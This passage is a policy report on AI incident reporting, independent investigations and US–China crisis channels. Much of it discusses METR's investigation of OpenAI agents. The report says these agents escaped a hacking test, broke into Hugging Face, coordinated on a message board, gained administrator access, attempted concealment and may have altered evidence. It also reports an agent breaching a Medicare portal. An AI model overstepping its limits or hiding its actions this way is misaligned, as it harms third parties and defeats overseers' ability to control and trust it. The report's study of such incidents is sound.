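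The AI Incident Database is smaller and has human editors, who work mainly from press reports. Sean McGregor, an engineer, began work on it in 2018 because he thought AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, writes that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, bringing its incident numbers up to 1618. The new incidents include fraud with cloned voices, invented citations in court filings, and robotaxis driving into floods. Only 11 of the 148 fall under agents and cybersecurity, partly because the editors processed several of July's agent incidents after the cutoff.

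McGregor (2026) concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies and governments have not contributed their own records to the database in the way he had hoped. The database therefore has little information that only a developer has, such as which safeguard failed and why.

Developers exchange some of that information privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the information-sharing agreement described above, and the Forum has piloted it among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Competitors who share technical information risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation that would reduce competition. The Forum addresses this risk by limiting members' use of what they receive to nine purposes, all tied to safety or security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. If Google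 learns from Meta about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, it can use the information to protect its own model but not to design a better product.

This looks like a reasonable answer to the antitrust objection, but outsiders learn very little from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which the Forum says led to concrete improvements. Those descriptions are too general for outsiders to judge how much members share or whether they hold back their worst failures. The scheme also excludes every developer outside the six, although the Forum wants to admit others and explore sharing with governments.

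The US government doesn't yet have a comparable record. The October guidance created channels for developers to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to the three agencies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), an account of a meeting with more than 400 participants, still lists sharing incident information as future work. In June 2026 members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333, which would define types of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to make reporting mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses.

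### Why the counts mislead

The number of reported incidents can rise while the number of actual incidents falls. Suppose that 100 incidents happen in one year and people report 10 percent of them, which produces 10 reports. The next year, companies improve their safeguards and only 80 incidents happen, but a new law and a simpler form raise the share that people report to 25 percent, which produces 20 reports. Conversely, if a lawsuit made companies afraid to report, incidents could rise from 80 to 100 while reports fell from 20 to 10, and officials might mistake the drop in reports for an improvement in safety.

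The number of reported AI incidents depends on how many occur and what share of them people report, and existing records do not measure that share. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, noted that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. AI may well have been doing more harm, since many more people were using it, but journalists were also more interested in the subject. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the figures depend on media reports and are probably too low, and that the database's editors keep adding incidents to past years' counts.

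The editors' choices can change the numbers considerably. The database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, 108 in the next quarter, 109 in the one after that, and 148 in the quarter that ended in July 2026. The last increase may partly reflect how the editors searched rather than a surge in harm. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election there and then searched local news for earlier cases. Some entries in the batch describe events from 2020 and 2021. Atherton had also been searching Balkan news sources in the preceding quarter for incidents that the database had missed.

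Whether a trend rises or falls can depend on the comparison. According to the OECD's monitor, AI incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

These counts can still show that a kind of failure occurs, which is often what an engineer needs to know. To learn whether incidents are becoming more common, auditors would have to estimate the reporting rate, for example by examining a random sample of agent runs from a developer's logs. If they found 20 incidents in the sample and the developer had reported 5 of them, the best estimate would be 25 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent, so auditors would need a much larger sample to detect a change like the one in the example above.

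### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

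The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had technical expertise and no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it accounts of mistakes and close calls. NASA's analysts read them, alert the FAA to urgent hazards, remove identifying details, and publish a selection in a public database. The system has collected more than two million reports and now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

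Reporting gives pilots only narrow immunity. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence over a violation if it was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, the pilot filed a report within 10 days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It can still record the violation. The policy gives pilots a reason to report honest mistakes without protecting deliberate violations.

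AI could fairly easily meet one condition for this success, which is that reports go to a body that does not punish. NIST writes standards and does not fine companies, so it could collect AI incident reports as NASA collects aviation ones. Removing names would work much less well than it does in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that build the most capable models. For example, anyone who read an anonymous report about 1,200 agents forming a message board during a hacking test would know that the company was OpenAI.

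The FAA can waive the penalties that pilots fear, but AI developers worry at least as much about private lawsuits, which no regulator can waive. McGregor points out that a court can force a company to hand over its incident records. He cites the March 2026 verdict that found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This would help each company fix its products, but its competitors would learn nothing. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because governments already have decades of practice in sharing software vulnerabilities and the politics are easier. This is a sensible start, but a security-only record could miss a case like the visa forms.

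Individual employees might be a better source than their companies. An engineer who reports a near miss does not expect to pay damages but may lose their job, so a confidential channel would need to protect engineers from their employers. Withholding the engineer's name would often not be enough, because so few people know about any given incident that managers could guess who wrote the report.

### The nuclear event scale

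A record with thousands of entries needs a way to separate minor events from serious ones. The nuclear industry has used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale since 1990, when the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it. The scale runs from 1 to 7, with 0 for events that have no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident is rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7.

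*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. It proposes a common framework that would help countries escalate the same kinds of incident while leaving each free to choose its own response.

After a nuclear accident, regulators can estimate how much radioactive material escaped and what dose people received, and a neighbouring country can check with its own instruments. There is no single unit for measuring AI incidents as different as a stolen password, a false police tip and a model that deceives its engineers.

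However, one part of the nuclear scale would transfer well to AI. It also rates events that released no radiation, based on how many layers of protection failed and how many remained, and such events can reach level 3. A similar AI scale could rate incidents by whether an agent left its test environment, whether it reached the internet, whether it entered somebody else's computers, and whether a person or a working safeguard could still have stopped it. The break-in at Hugging Face would then score far above the visa forms, whereas a scale based only on harm would place both near the bottom because neither injured anyone.

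Grading an incident's severity takes time and should not delay notification. Japanese authorities first rated the Fukushima accident 4 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, raised it to 5 within a week, and raised it to 7 a month after the accident began. Countries rate their own accidents, so they can understate embarrassing ones. AI developers that graded their own incidents would have the same temptation, and outsiders would have fewer instruments to check their ratings.

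### METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents

Incident records depend on accurate accounts, and companies may not judge their own failures impartially. According to The Decoder, the evaluator METR proposed in late July 2026 that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth to find out what drove the agents' behaviour and how training had produced it. Independent researchers would ideally carry out these investigations, or at least review them.

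On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed that METR would investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The investigation was limited to seven questions, on topics such as the agents' instructions, reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. OpenAI had requested one of the questions, on whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. METR had also proposed examining whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern and how it had arisen in training, but the agreement left out both.

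Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clear up questions about the data and once to provide more. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

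OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it added a set of 1,196, covering most of the agents that had used the message board. The investigators had believed that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. From the new transcripts, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

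The investigators could not have read all this material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators. OpenAI provided free credits for Sol's usage, which would otherwise have cost about $400,000. METR took no other payment.

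OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but it had agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. According to Redwood Research, a statement at the top would indicate whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not acknowledge. METR stated that OpenAI had not. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR admits in a footnote that, when making judgement calls, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

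OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and drew on METR and Redwood's work in its own analysis. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

The independent investigation was worthwhile because it produced a detailed public account that other developers can learn from, including findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But it covered a limited set of questions and did not establish whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

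### A standing investigation board

The US National Transportation Safety Board is responsible under federal law for investigating civil aviation accidents, and it can compel companies to produce evidence. Airlines and manufacturers contribute engineers who understand the aircraft, but the board decides what to ask and writes the report. It cannot fine anyone or change aviation rules. Federal law also bars plaintiffs from using the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages, although they can still use the underlying facts.

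CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. Such an agency could have asked about OpenAI's safeguards whether or not the company agreed, and its later investigations would not have depended on invitations from other companies. It would also keep records of earlier cases, and it would have many to compare, since METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

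Air accident investigators can examine a manufacturer's secret designs without publishing them, and a board could treat AI companies' most valuable secrets the same way, though the companies would object to the board seeing them. The board would also need its own computing budget and access to models from several companies. Otherwise, it would end up using a developer's model to investigate that same model.

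A board with compulsory access is not a low-cost measure. It needs legislation, permanent staff and a right to enter laboratories, and a government could not create it in the weeks after a crisis. Developers could, at low cost, agree in advance on the terms for an outside investigation: the investigators choose the questions, the company may remove only trade secrets and details of unrepaired flaws, and engineers copy the logs to a separate system as soon as they discover an incident. Prompt copying would have helped METR. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held it, and METR could not rule out that they had altered the evidence.

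## Crisis channels between states for AI incidents

Reporting laws and investigations mostly operate inside one country, but an escaped AI agent can easily cross borders. If one broke out of a test in California and entered a server in Shanghai, the server's operators would see an intrusion from an American company. The Chinese government would then have to judge whether the United States had attacked it, and a crisis channel could give it the facts before it decided.

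### What the channel would be for

The simplest message is a warning. For example, an American official might tell a Chinese official that a developer has lost control of some agents, which networks they have entered, and how to recognise their traffic. The recipient can block that traffic without having to trust the sender's account of how the agents escaped.

If China has already noticed the intrusion, an American official's claim that nobody ordered it is harder to believe, because a government that had ordered it would say the same. The official can help by adding something the Chinese side can check, such as a time when the developer will cut off the agents, after which the traffic should stop. The cutoff wouldn't prove that the intrusion was an accident, because an attacker can also call off an attack, but it would end the intrusion.

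An early warning is much better evidence of an accident than a denial that comes after the victim has complained, because a real attacker who warned the victim would lose the advantage of surprise.

A government could also use the channel to ask for help. Agents that escaped from an American developer might rent computers from a Chinese cloud company or copy themselves onto a server in China. The developer could not switch those machines off, but Chinese officials could order the owner to do it. Governments will probably be slowest to send this kind of message, because it means admitting that they cannot contain their own country's technology.

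### From the Manhattan proposal to the September texts

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan, four days before Xi Jinping was due at the White House. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The US kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had consistently pressed to reopen them. Chinese officials confirmed that AI had come up but did not say whether they accepted the proposal.

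Accounts of what the leaders agreed that week conflict, partly because some commentators wrote too early. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, described the summit on 25 September as ending without a formal AI agreement. Late that night in Washington, the White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

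The two governments' texts agree on the main points. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and both record an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ in three details:

- The Americans wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese wrote that the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it.
- The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.
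- The American text refers throughout to "super intelligence" or "SI", and the Chinese text to AI.

The United States and China use different terms for AI, which could cause trouble. The Sentinel's *Trump, Xi Agree to Establish Bilateral Communication Channel for AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the White House's statement that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry did not adopt the term. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, but most specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. A Chinese duty officer who read the term in the narrower sense might conclude that the agreement did not cover an ordinary coding agent loose in a hospital network.

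The word "next" in both texts implies an earlier exchange. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) wrote on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, which suggests the Manhattan talks counted as the first round.

The ministry also listed a separate agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If both projects succeed, the governments could exchange messages about an intrusion by an AI agent on two lines, one civilian and one military. They would need to decide which line to use, or a Chinese general and a Chinese vice premier could receive different accounts of the same event.

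### November and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing models, and that he described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. His remarks reflected American hopes more than anything the two governments had agreed. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list model testing or human authority over important decisions among the subjects for the talks. Neither government had announced a date for the November exchange.

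Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official news agency published its Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), the same day (Yang and Wang, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely, guard against AI safety risks, and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

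The English version of Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), confirms that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. That plan could cover the channel, but the published accounts do not describe its contents.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave NBC after the meeting, as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed how to define them. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

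Bessent was more specific the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also mentioned "other safeguards" but didn't name any. The promise about military operations may have value, but it doesn't help anyone report an escaped agent. Apart from that promise, the guardrails are only an interest that both leaders expressed in conversation.

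### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the dialogue had held its November session. The leaders did discuss AI in November, and if the "next exchange" meant the Shenzhen summit, as the Yonhap news agency had suggested in September, the governments kept their promise. But a few minutes on AI in a meeting that also covered Taiwan, tariffs and farm products is a poor substitute for a working session between specialists. Officials may have met privately, though both governments would have had good reason to announce a meeting.

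There is also no public sign that the channel is operating. Officials have spoken of agreeing to it and setting it up, but none has announced an opening date, a test or a first message. In early December, the channel was probably still an agreement in principle. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, an obvious occasion to announce more.

Very little is known about how the channel would operate:

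| Question | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Washington proposed covering national security events, and Bessent later spoke of serious incidents | The threshold, whether near misses count, and who decides |
| Staff | Bessent and He Lifeng led the September talks | Which office in each capital will send and receive messages, and during which hours |
| Response time | Bessent expects either side to notify the other swiftly | Any deadline for sending a warning or acknowledging one |
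| Duty to answer | Nothing | Whether the recipient must acknowledge a message, reply to it or help |

Governments have reasons to keep some of this secret. A published phone number would attract prank calls, and a published threshold would show attackers how much they could do without setting off an alert. But each government could say that a trigger and a staffed desk exist without giving details, and neither has.

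The most serious gap is probably the lack of an agreed trigger for sending a message. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have not agreed which incidents call for a message or how the recipient should respond, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Without a trigger, a cautious official can always justify waiting for more facts.

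It is also unclear how information from a developer would reach the channel. The Treasury led the negotiations for the United States, but a Department of War official is designing the federal process for developers' reports, and California's reports go to a state emergency office. No public document connects either office to the people who would write to Beijing.

### What a working channel needs

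A crisis channel first requires someone on duty in each capital at all hours. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter and 12 in summer, so ordinary office hours in the two capitals never overlap. Staffing one position around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes about five people, allowing for holidays. Each shift needs one person who reads the other country's language well and another who understands AI systems, so each capital would need about ten people, which either government could easily afford.

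The recipient then has to be sure that the message comes from the other government. Criminals already clone voices for fraud, so a familiar voice on the telephone is now weak evidence of who is calling. Officials from the two countries could meet and exchange cryptographic keys, which are codes that let a computer check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it. They could also agree to confirm urgent messages by a separate route, such as an embassy.

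The equipment for a crisis channel should not be connected to any network that an escaped agent could reach. Agents that gained administrator access to the channel could forge a warning or delete a real one. OpenAI's agents gained such access to the computers hosting their message board.

Written messages are better than calls for most of this work. Text gives the translator time, leaves a record, and can carry technical details, such as network addresses, that people easily mishear. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the new channel to a Cold War "red telephone", but the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 was a teleprinter link.

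The two sides should agree on a short form in English and Chinese before they need it. A useful first message would cover these points:

- whether it is a warning, a denial or a request for help
- which networks in the recipient's country the AI system has entered, and since when
- how to recognise its traffic
- whether the developer can still stop it
- what the sender wants the recipient to do or avoid doing
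- when the next message will follow

Most answers on the form can be options that translators on both sides have already approved. "We have lost control of the system" and "we have limited control of the system" could lead to very different decisions in Beijing, so nobody should have to choose between two possible translations during a crisis. The form should also define "AI incident" and "SI incident" as the same thing.

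Regular tests would catch ordinary failures, such as expired keys and officials who have changed jobs. Some tests should come at night and without notice, because a scheduled test at a convenient hour shows only that the equipment works. Exchanging a message every week also lets a desk send a minor warning without causing the alarm that any message would cause after two years of silence.

The duty officers need a way to reach someone with authority. The American officer needs permission in advance to send a first warning, because a draft that has to pass through several departments and the president's staff will arrive late. The Chinese officer needs permission to acknowledge it at once, on the understanding that an acknowledgement concedes nothing. Each also needs a list of senior officials to wake and needs to be reasonably confident that doing so will not end their own career. Equipment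 alone does not ensure that a leader will answer, as China showed in 2023 when it refused to take the American defence secretary's call.

### One message from San Francisco to Beijing

A hypothetical case shows where delays occur. At 6 p.m. on a Friday in December, a monitoring system at a developer in San Francisco flags odd traffic. AI agents in a security test have reached the internet and entered the network of a port operator in China. It is 9 p.m. in Washington and 10 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing.

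The engineers first assume that the traffic belongs to the test and take four hours to establish that it does not. The company's lawyers and executives then argue about whether they have to report it and to whom, and their email reaches a federal office at 4 a.m. Washington time. An official reads it at 9 a.m. Several departments spend six hours discussing whether to tell China and whether doing so would embarrass the United States. A translator prepares the message, which reaches Beijing at 5 a.m. on Sunday. The officer there needs until 8 a.m. to check that it is genuine and find a senior official who can decide what to do.

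The process takes 22 hours, and 18 of them pass before anyone starts work on the message. The table compares this with the same case after some preparation. All the times are guesses, but not extreme ones.

| Step | Without preparation | With preparation | What saves the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers establish that the agents have escaped | 4 hours | 1 hour | A rule that allows a preliminary report on reasonable belief |
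| The company decides to report and sends its notice | 3 hours | 15 minutes | A clear trigger and a named office |
| A federal official reads and understands it | 5 hours | 15 minutes | A desk staffed at night |
| The government decides to tell China | 6 hours | 30 minutes | Permission in advance to send a first warning |
| Staff translate and send the message | 1 hour | 15 minutes | A form in both languages |
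| The Chinese desk checks it and reaches a decision-maker | 3 hours | 45 minutes | Keys already exchanged and a list of whom to wake |
| Total | 22 hours | 3 hours | |

Suppose the port operator's own engineers notice the intrusion at 3 p.m. on Saturday, Beijing time. Under China's cybersecurity reporting measures, an operator of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident to the authorities within one hour, so officials hear by 4 p.m. that somebody using an American company's computers has broken into a Chinese port. Without preparation, the American explanation arrives 13 hours later. By then Chinese officials may already have shut the port, briefed the leadership or begun to plan a response, and the explanation will look like an excuse.

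With preparation, the warning reaches Beijing at about 12:15 p.m. on Saturday, nearly three hours before the port's engineers see anything. The operator can block the agents, and Chinese officials have good reason to believe the intrusion was an accident.

Both timelines begin when the developer's alarm goes off, so they leave out any earlier delay in detection. That delay may matter most, because no diplomatic arrangement can pass on a warning that the developer has not yet recognised.

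### Other designs

The autonomous incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 concerned armed drones and ships, which other forces can see. If a drone flies at a warship, the ship's crew can tell where the drone is and usually whose it is. An AI agent inside a computer network is harder to trace because it may use stolen passwords and rented servers in several countries, so the victim may not know whom to ask. An AI channel therefore needs to accept questions, such as "is this traffic yours?", as well as warnings, and the recipient needs a way to put those questions to its developers quickly.

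Their proposal includes advance notice of deployments in disputed areas, which would transfer well to AI. The equivalent would be a short notice that a developer was about to run a large test of agents with hacking skills, with instructions for recognising any traffic that escaped. Developers would dislike telling a foreign government about their tests, even in general terms, and the notices would show roughly when each country was testing powerful models. The two governments would probably need to use a simpler channel for a while first.

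CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, is broader than a line between two capitals. The institute says it aims to build a resilient global communications system to keep conflicts from starting or escalating. Resilience is useful because a serious AI incident might disable the networks officials normally use to talk to each other. Global membership also helps, since not all incidents will involve the United States and China. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, even a perfect line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped the Australian government. But a system with many members takes longer to negotiate and gives more people access to sensitive messages. A bilateral channel with a well-designed form could start first, and other countries could adopt the same form later.

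Another approach is to connect the developers directly. Stanciuc cites a report in the newspaper Nikkei that American officials intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. OpenAI also called for secure channels in September 2026. Engineers at two companies could exchange technical facts faster than their governments could, and might exchange better ones. But a company cannot credibly tell Beijing that the US government did not order an attack, and it has no authority to ask Chinese police to switch off a server. Direct contact between laboratories would usefully supplement a channel between governments, though developers would need legal permission to share security information with a foreign rival.

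### Objections

One objection is that a government could use the channel to lie. It could launch a cyberattack with AI agents, report that they had escaped, and hope the victim would hold back while the agents finished their work. Authentication would not prevent this, because the message really would come from that government.

How much a recipient should believe a message depends on how much more often an honest sender would send it than a liar would. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Washington would give early warning of 60 percent of accidents, but an attacker would do so for only 5 percent of attacks, because the warning would spoil most of them. An early warning then raises the chance of an accident from 50 percent to about 92 percent (0.60 divided by 0.65). If a denial after the victim complains would follow 95 percent of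 accidents and 90 percent of attacks, it raises the chance only to about 51 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why officials should give weight to early warnings and very little to late denials.

The recipient can also block the agents and disconnect the affected computers at once, without first deciding whether the agents escaped or somebody sent them. A message on the channel is a reason to delay retaliation, but it should never delay defence. If both governments followed that rule, a government that lied about an escape would gain some time before retaliation but no extra time inside the victim's network.

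A second objection is that honest messages reveal weaknesses. A warning shows a rival that a developer's controls failed, and perhaps how. It may also reveal that the developer has a model that can break into a well-defended network. China might likewise not want to confirm which of the port operator's systems the agents had entered. Bessent himself says that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and officials who think this way will not volunteer much information.

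The first message can leave most of this out. The recipient needs to know where the agents are and how to block them, but not which flaw let them out or how the developer trained the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports. Withholding sensitive details answers the objection fairly well for warnings, but less well for requests for help, because a foreign engineer trying to shut down an agent may need to know a good deal about how it behaves. The two governments should probably not count on such requests until they have built some trust.

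The channel might also make developers and governments less careful. A developer might spend less on containing its agents if it expected diplomats to smooth over any accident, and a government might tolerate risky tests because it could apologise afterwards. Companies seem unlikely to be affected much, because they can still be sued after disclosing an incident. California sued OpenAI even though the company had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. States are harder to hold to account, because no court can easily make one government pay another for a software accident.

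The two governments could reduce the danger by stating in the agreement that sending a warning does not lessen anyone's responsibility for damage. Adding this sentence would require no spending and would let the victim accept a warning without giving up its claim. They could also require the sender to report within a few weeks what it had changed. A government that reported the same kind of escape three times would then have to explain why its earlier repairs had failed.

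## How earlier hotlines and notification agreements performed

Governments have run crisis channels for more than sixty years, and planners of an AI channel can learn from them. The evidence is limited, and the best of it comes from one week in 1967. Washington and Moscow have never released an official list of when they used their hotline, and historians rely on memoirs and a few declassified files.

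### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take many hours to arrive. *Call Me Maybe*, a study of hotlines by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams through Western Union and hoped the messenger would not stop to chat. Khrushchev once replied over Radio Moscow because the diplomatic route was too slow.

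The idea for the hotline was already four years old when the Cuban Missile Crisis began. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested it to American officials. Washington formally proposed a link in April 1962, and Moscow submitted a draft treaty covering one in June, four months before the crisis. Those talks stalled, but after the crisis the two governments signed an agreement six months after a new American proposal. The line opened on 30 August 1963.

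Sources differ on when the Washington-Moscow hotline first carried a real message. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* gives November 1963, when Kennedy was assassinated, while Simon and Simon give June 1967. Barbara Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013) explains that the 1963 cables were unofficial and that the hotline was first used in an international crisis four years later.

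That crisis was the Six-Day War, in which Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The United States backed Israel, the Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and both had warships in the Mediterranean. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages.

| Date in 1967 | What the leaders sent | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May to 4 June | Nothing, although war was coming closer | War broke out on 5 June |
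| 5 June | Kosygin expressed a general wish for peace and hinted that Washington should press Israel | Little, since he proposed no concrete step |
| 6 June | Johnson denied that American aircraft had joined the war | Moscow asked its own ships, which confirmed this, and Soviet media dropped the accusation |
| 8 June | Johnson reported an attack on an American ship, the USS Liberty | Kosygin passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so |
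| 10 June | Kosygin threatened military action unless Israel stopped fighting | The leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting ended |

The exchanges of 6 and 8 June are the best evidence that a hotline can clear up a misunderstanding. American diplomats had already complained about the false reports through ordinary channels, with little effect. Johnson's message worked better, partly because it came from the president and partly because Moscow could check it. He reminded Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". But Kosygin never told him the result of the enquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had quietly dropped.

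Israel mistakenly attacked the Liberty, a surveillance ship, and killed 34 people, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. American forces raced to the scene, and a Soviet commander who saw them could have concluded that the United States was entering the war. Johnson explained the movement to Kosygin on the hotline, which was how Kosygin first learned of the attack.

On 10 June Kosygin used the same line to send a threat, which Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, later summarised as "if you want war, you will get war". Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast but sent calm replies. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment, and that a hotline can calm or inflame a crisis depending on what leaders send through it. He has a point, though the threat also showed Johnson how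 seriously Moscow took the danger to Syria while he could still press Israel to stop. Israel had also just finished capturing the Golan Heights, so it had less reason to continue.

*Call Me Maybe* classifies 18 of the war's 21 messages as crisis management, one as a threat and two as mixed or unclear. That breakdown is less reassuring than it looks, because counting messages doesn't measure their effect, and the one threat was probably the most dangerous message either leader sent all week.

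The equipment was also faster than the governments using it. On 6 June about ten hours passed between the Soviet leadership's decision on a message and its transmission. Johnson's answer reached Moscow after the two countries' ambassadors had begun negotiating in New York, too late to affect the Soviet position. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to find out over lunch how Washington would react if Moscow intervened, but the leaders settled the matter before the lunch began. Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline is poorly suited to negotiation, and that its speed can deprive leaders of information that arrives more slowly.

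### After 1967

The hotline then went unused for four years. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes of use during the Cold War, and several were far from its original purpose. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure", as he wrote in his memoirs. Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

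The hotline is not known to have been used in November 1983, when Soviet officials feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for a real attack. American leaders learned only later how alarmed Moscow had been, so they did not know there was a misunderstanding to correct. Just over a year later, a stray Soviet missile crashed in Finland, and Moscow reportedly used the hotline to explain that the launch was a mistake. That would be close to an ideal use of the hotline, but *Call Me Maybe* found little historical evidence that it happened.

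A 1971 agreement called on both countries to use the hotline to report accidents and military activities that the other might misread. A 1987 agreement added risk reduction centres. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report that the centres' staff test their line with human contact every two hours. They believe the centres have proven their worth but admit that the centres' contribution is hard to measure.

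### China's unanswered calls

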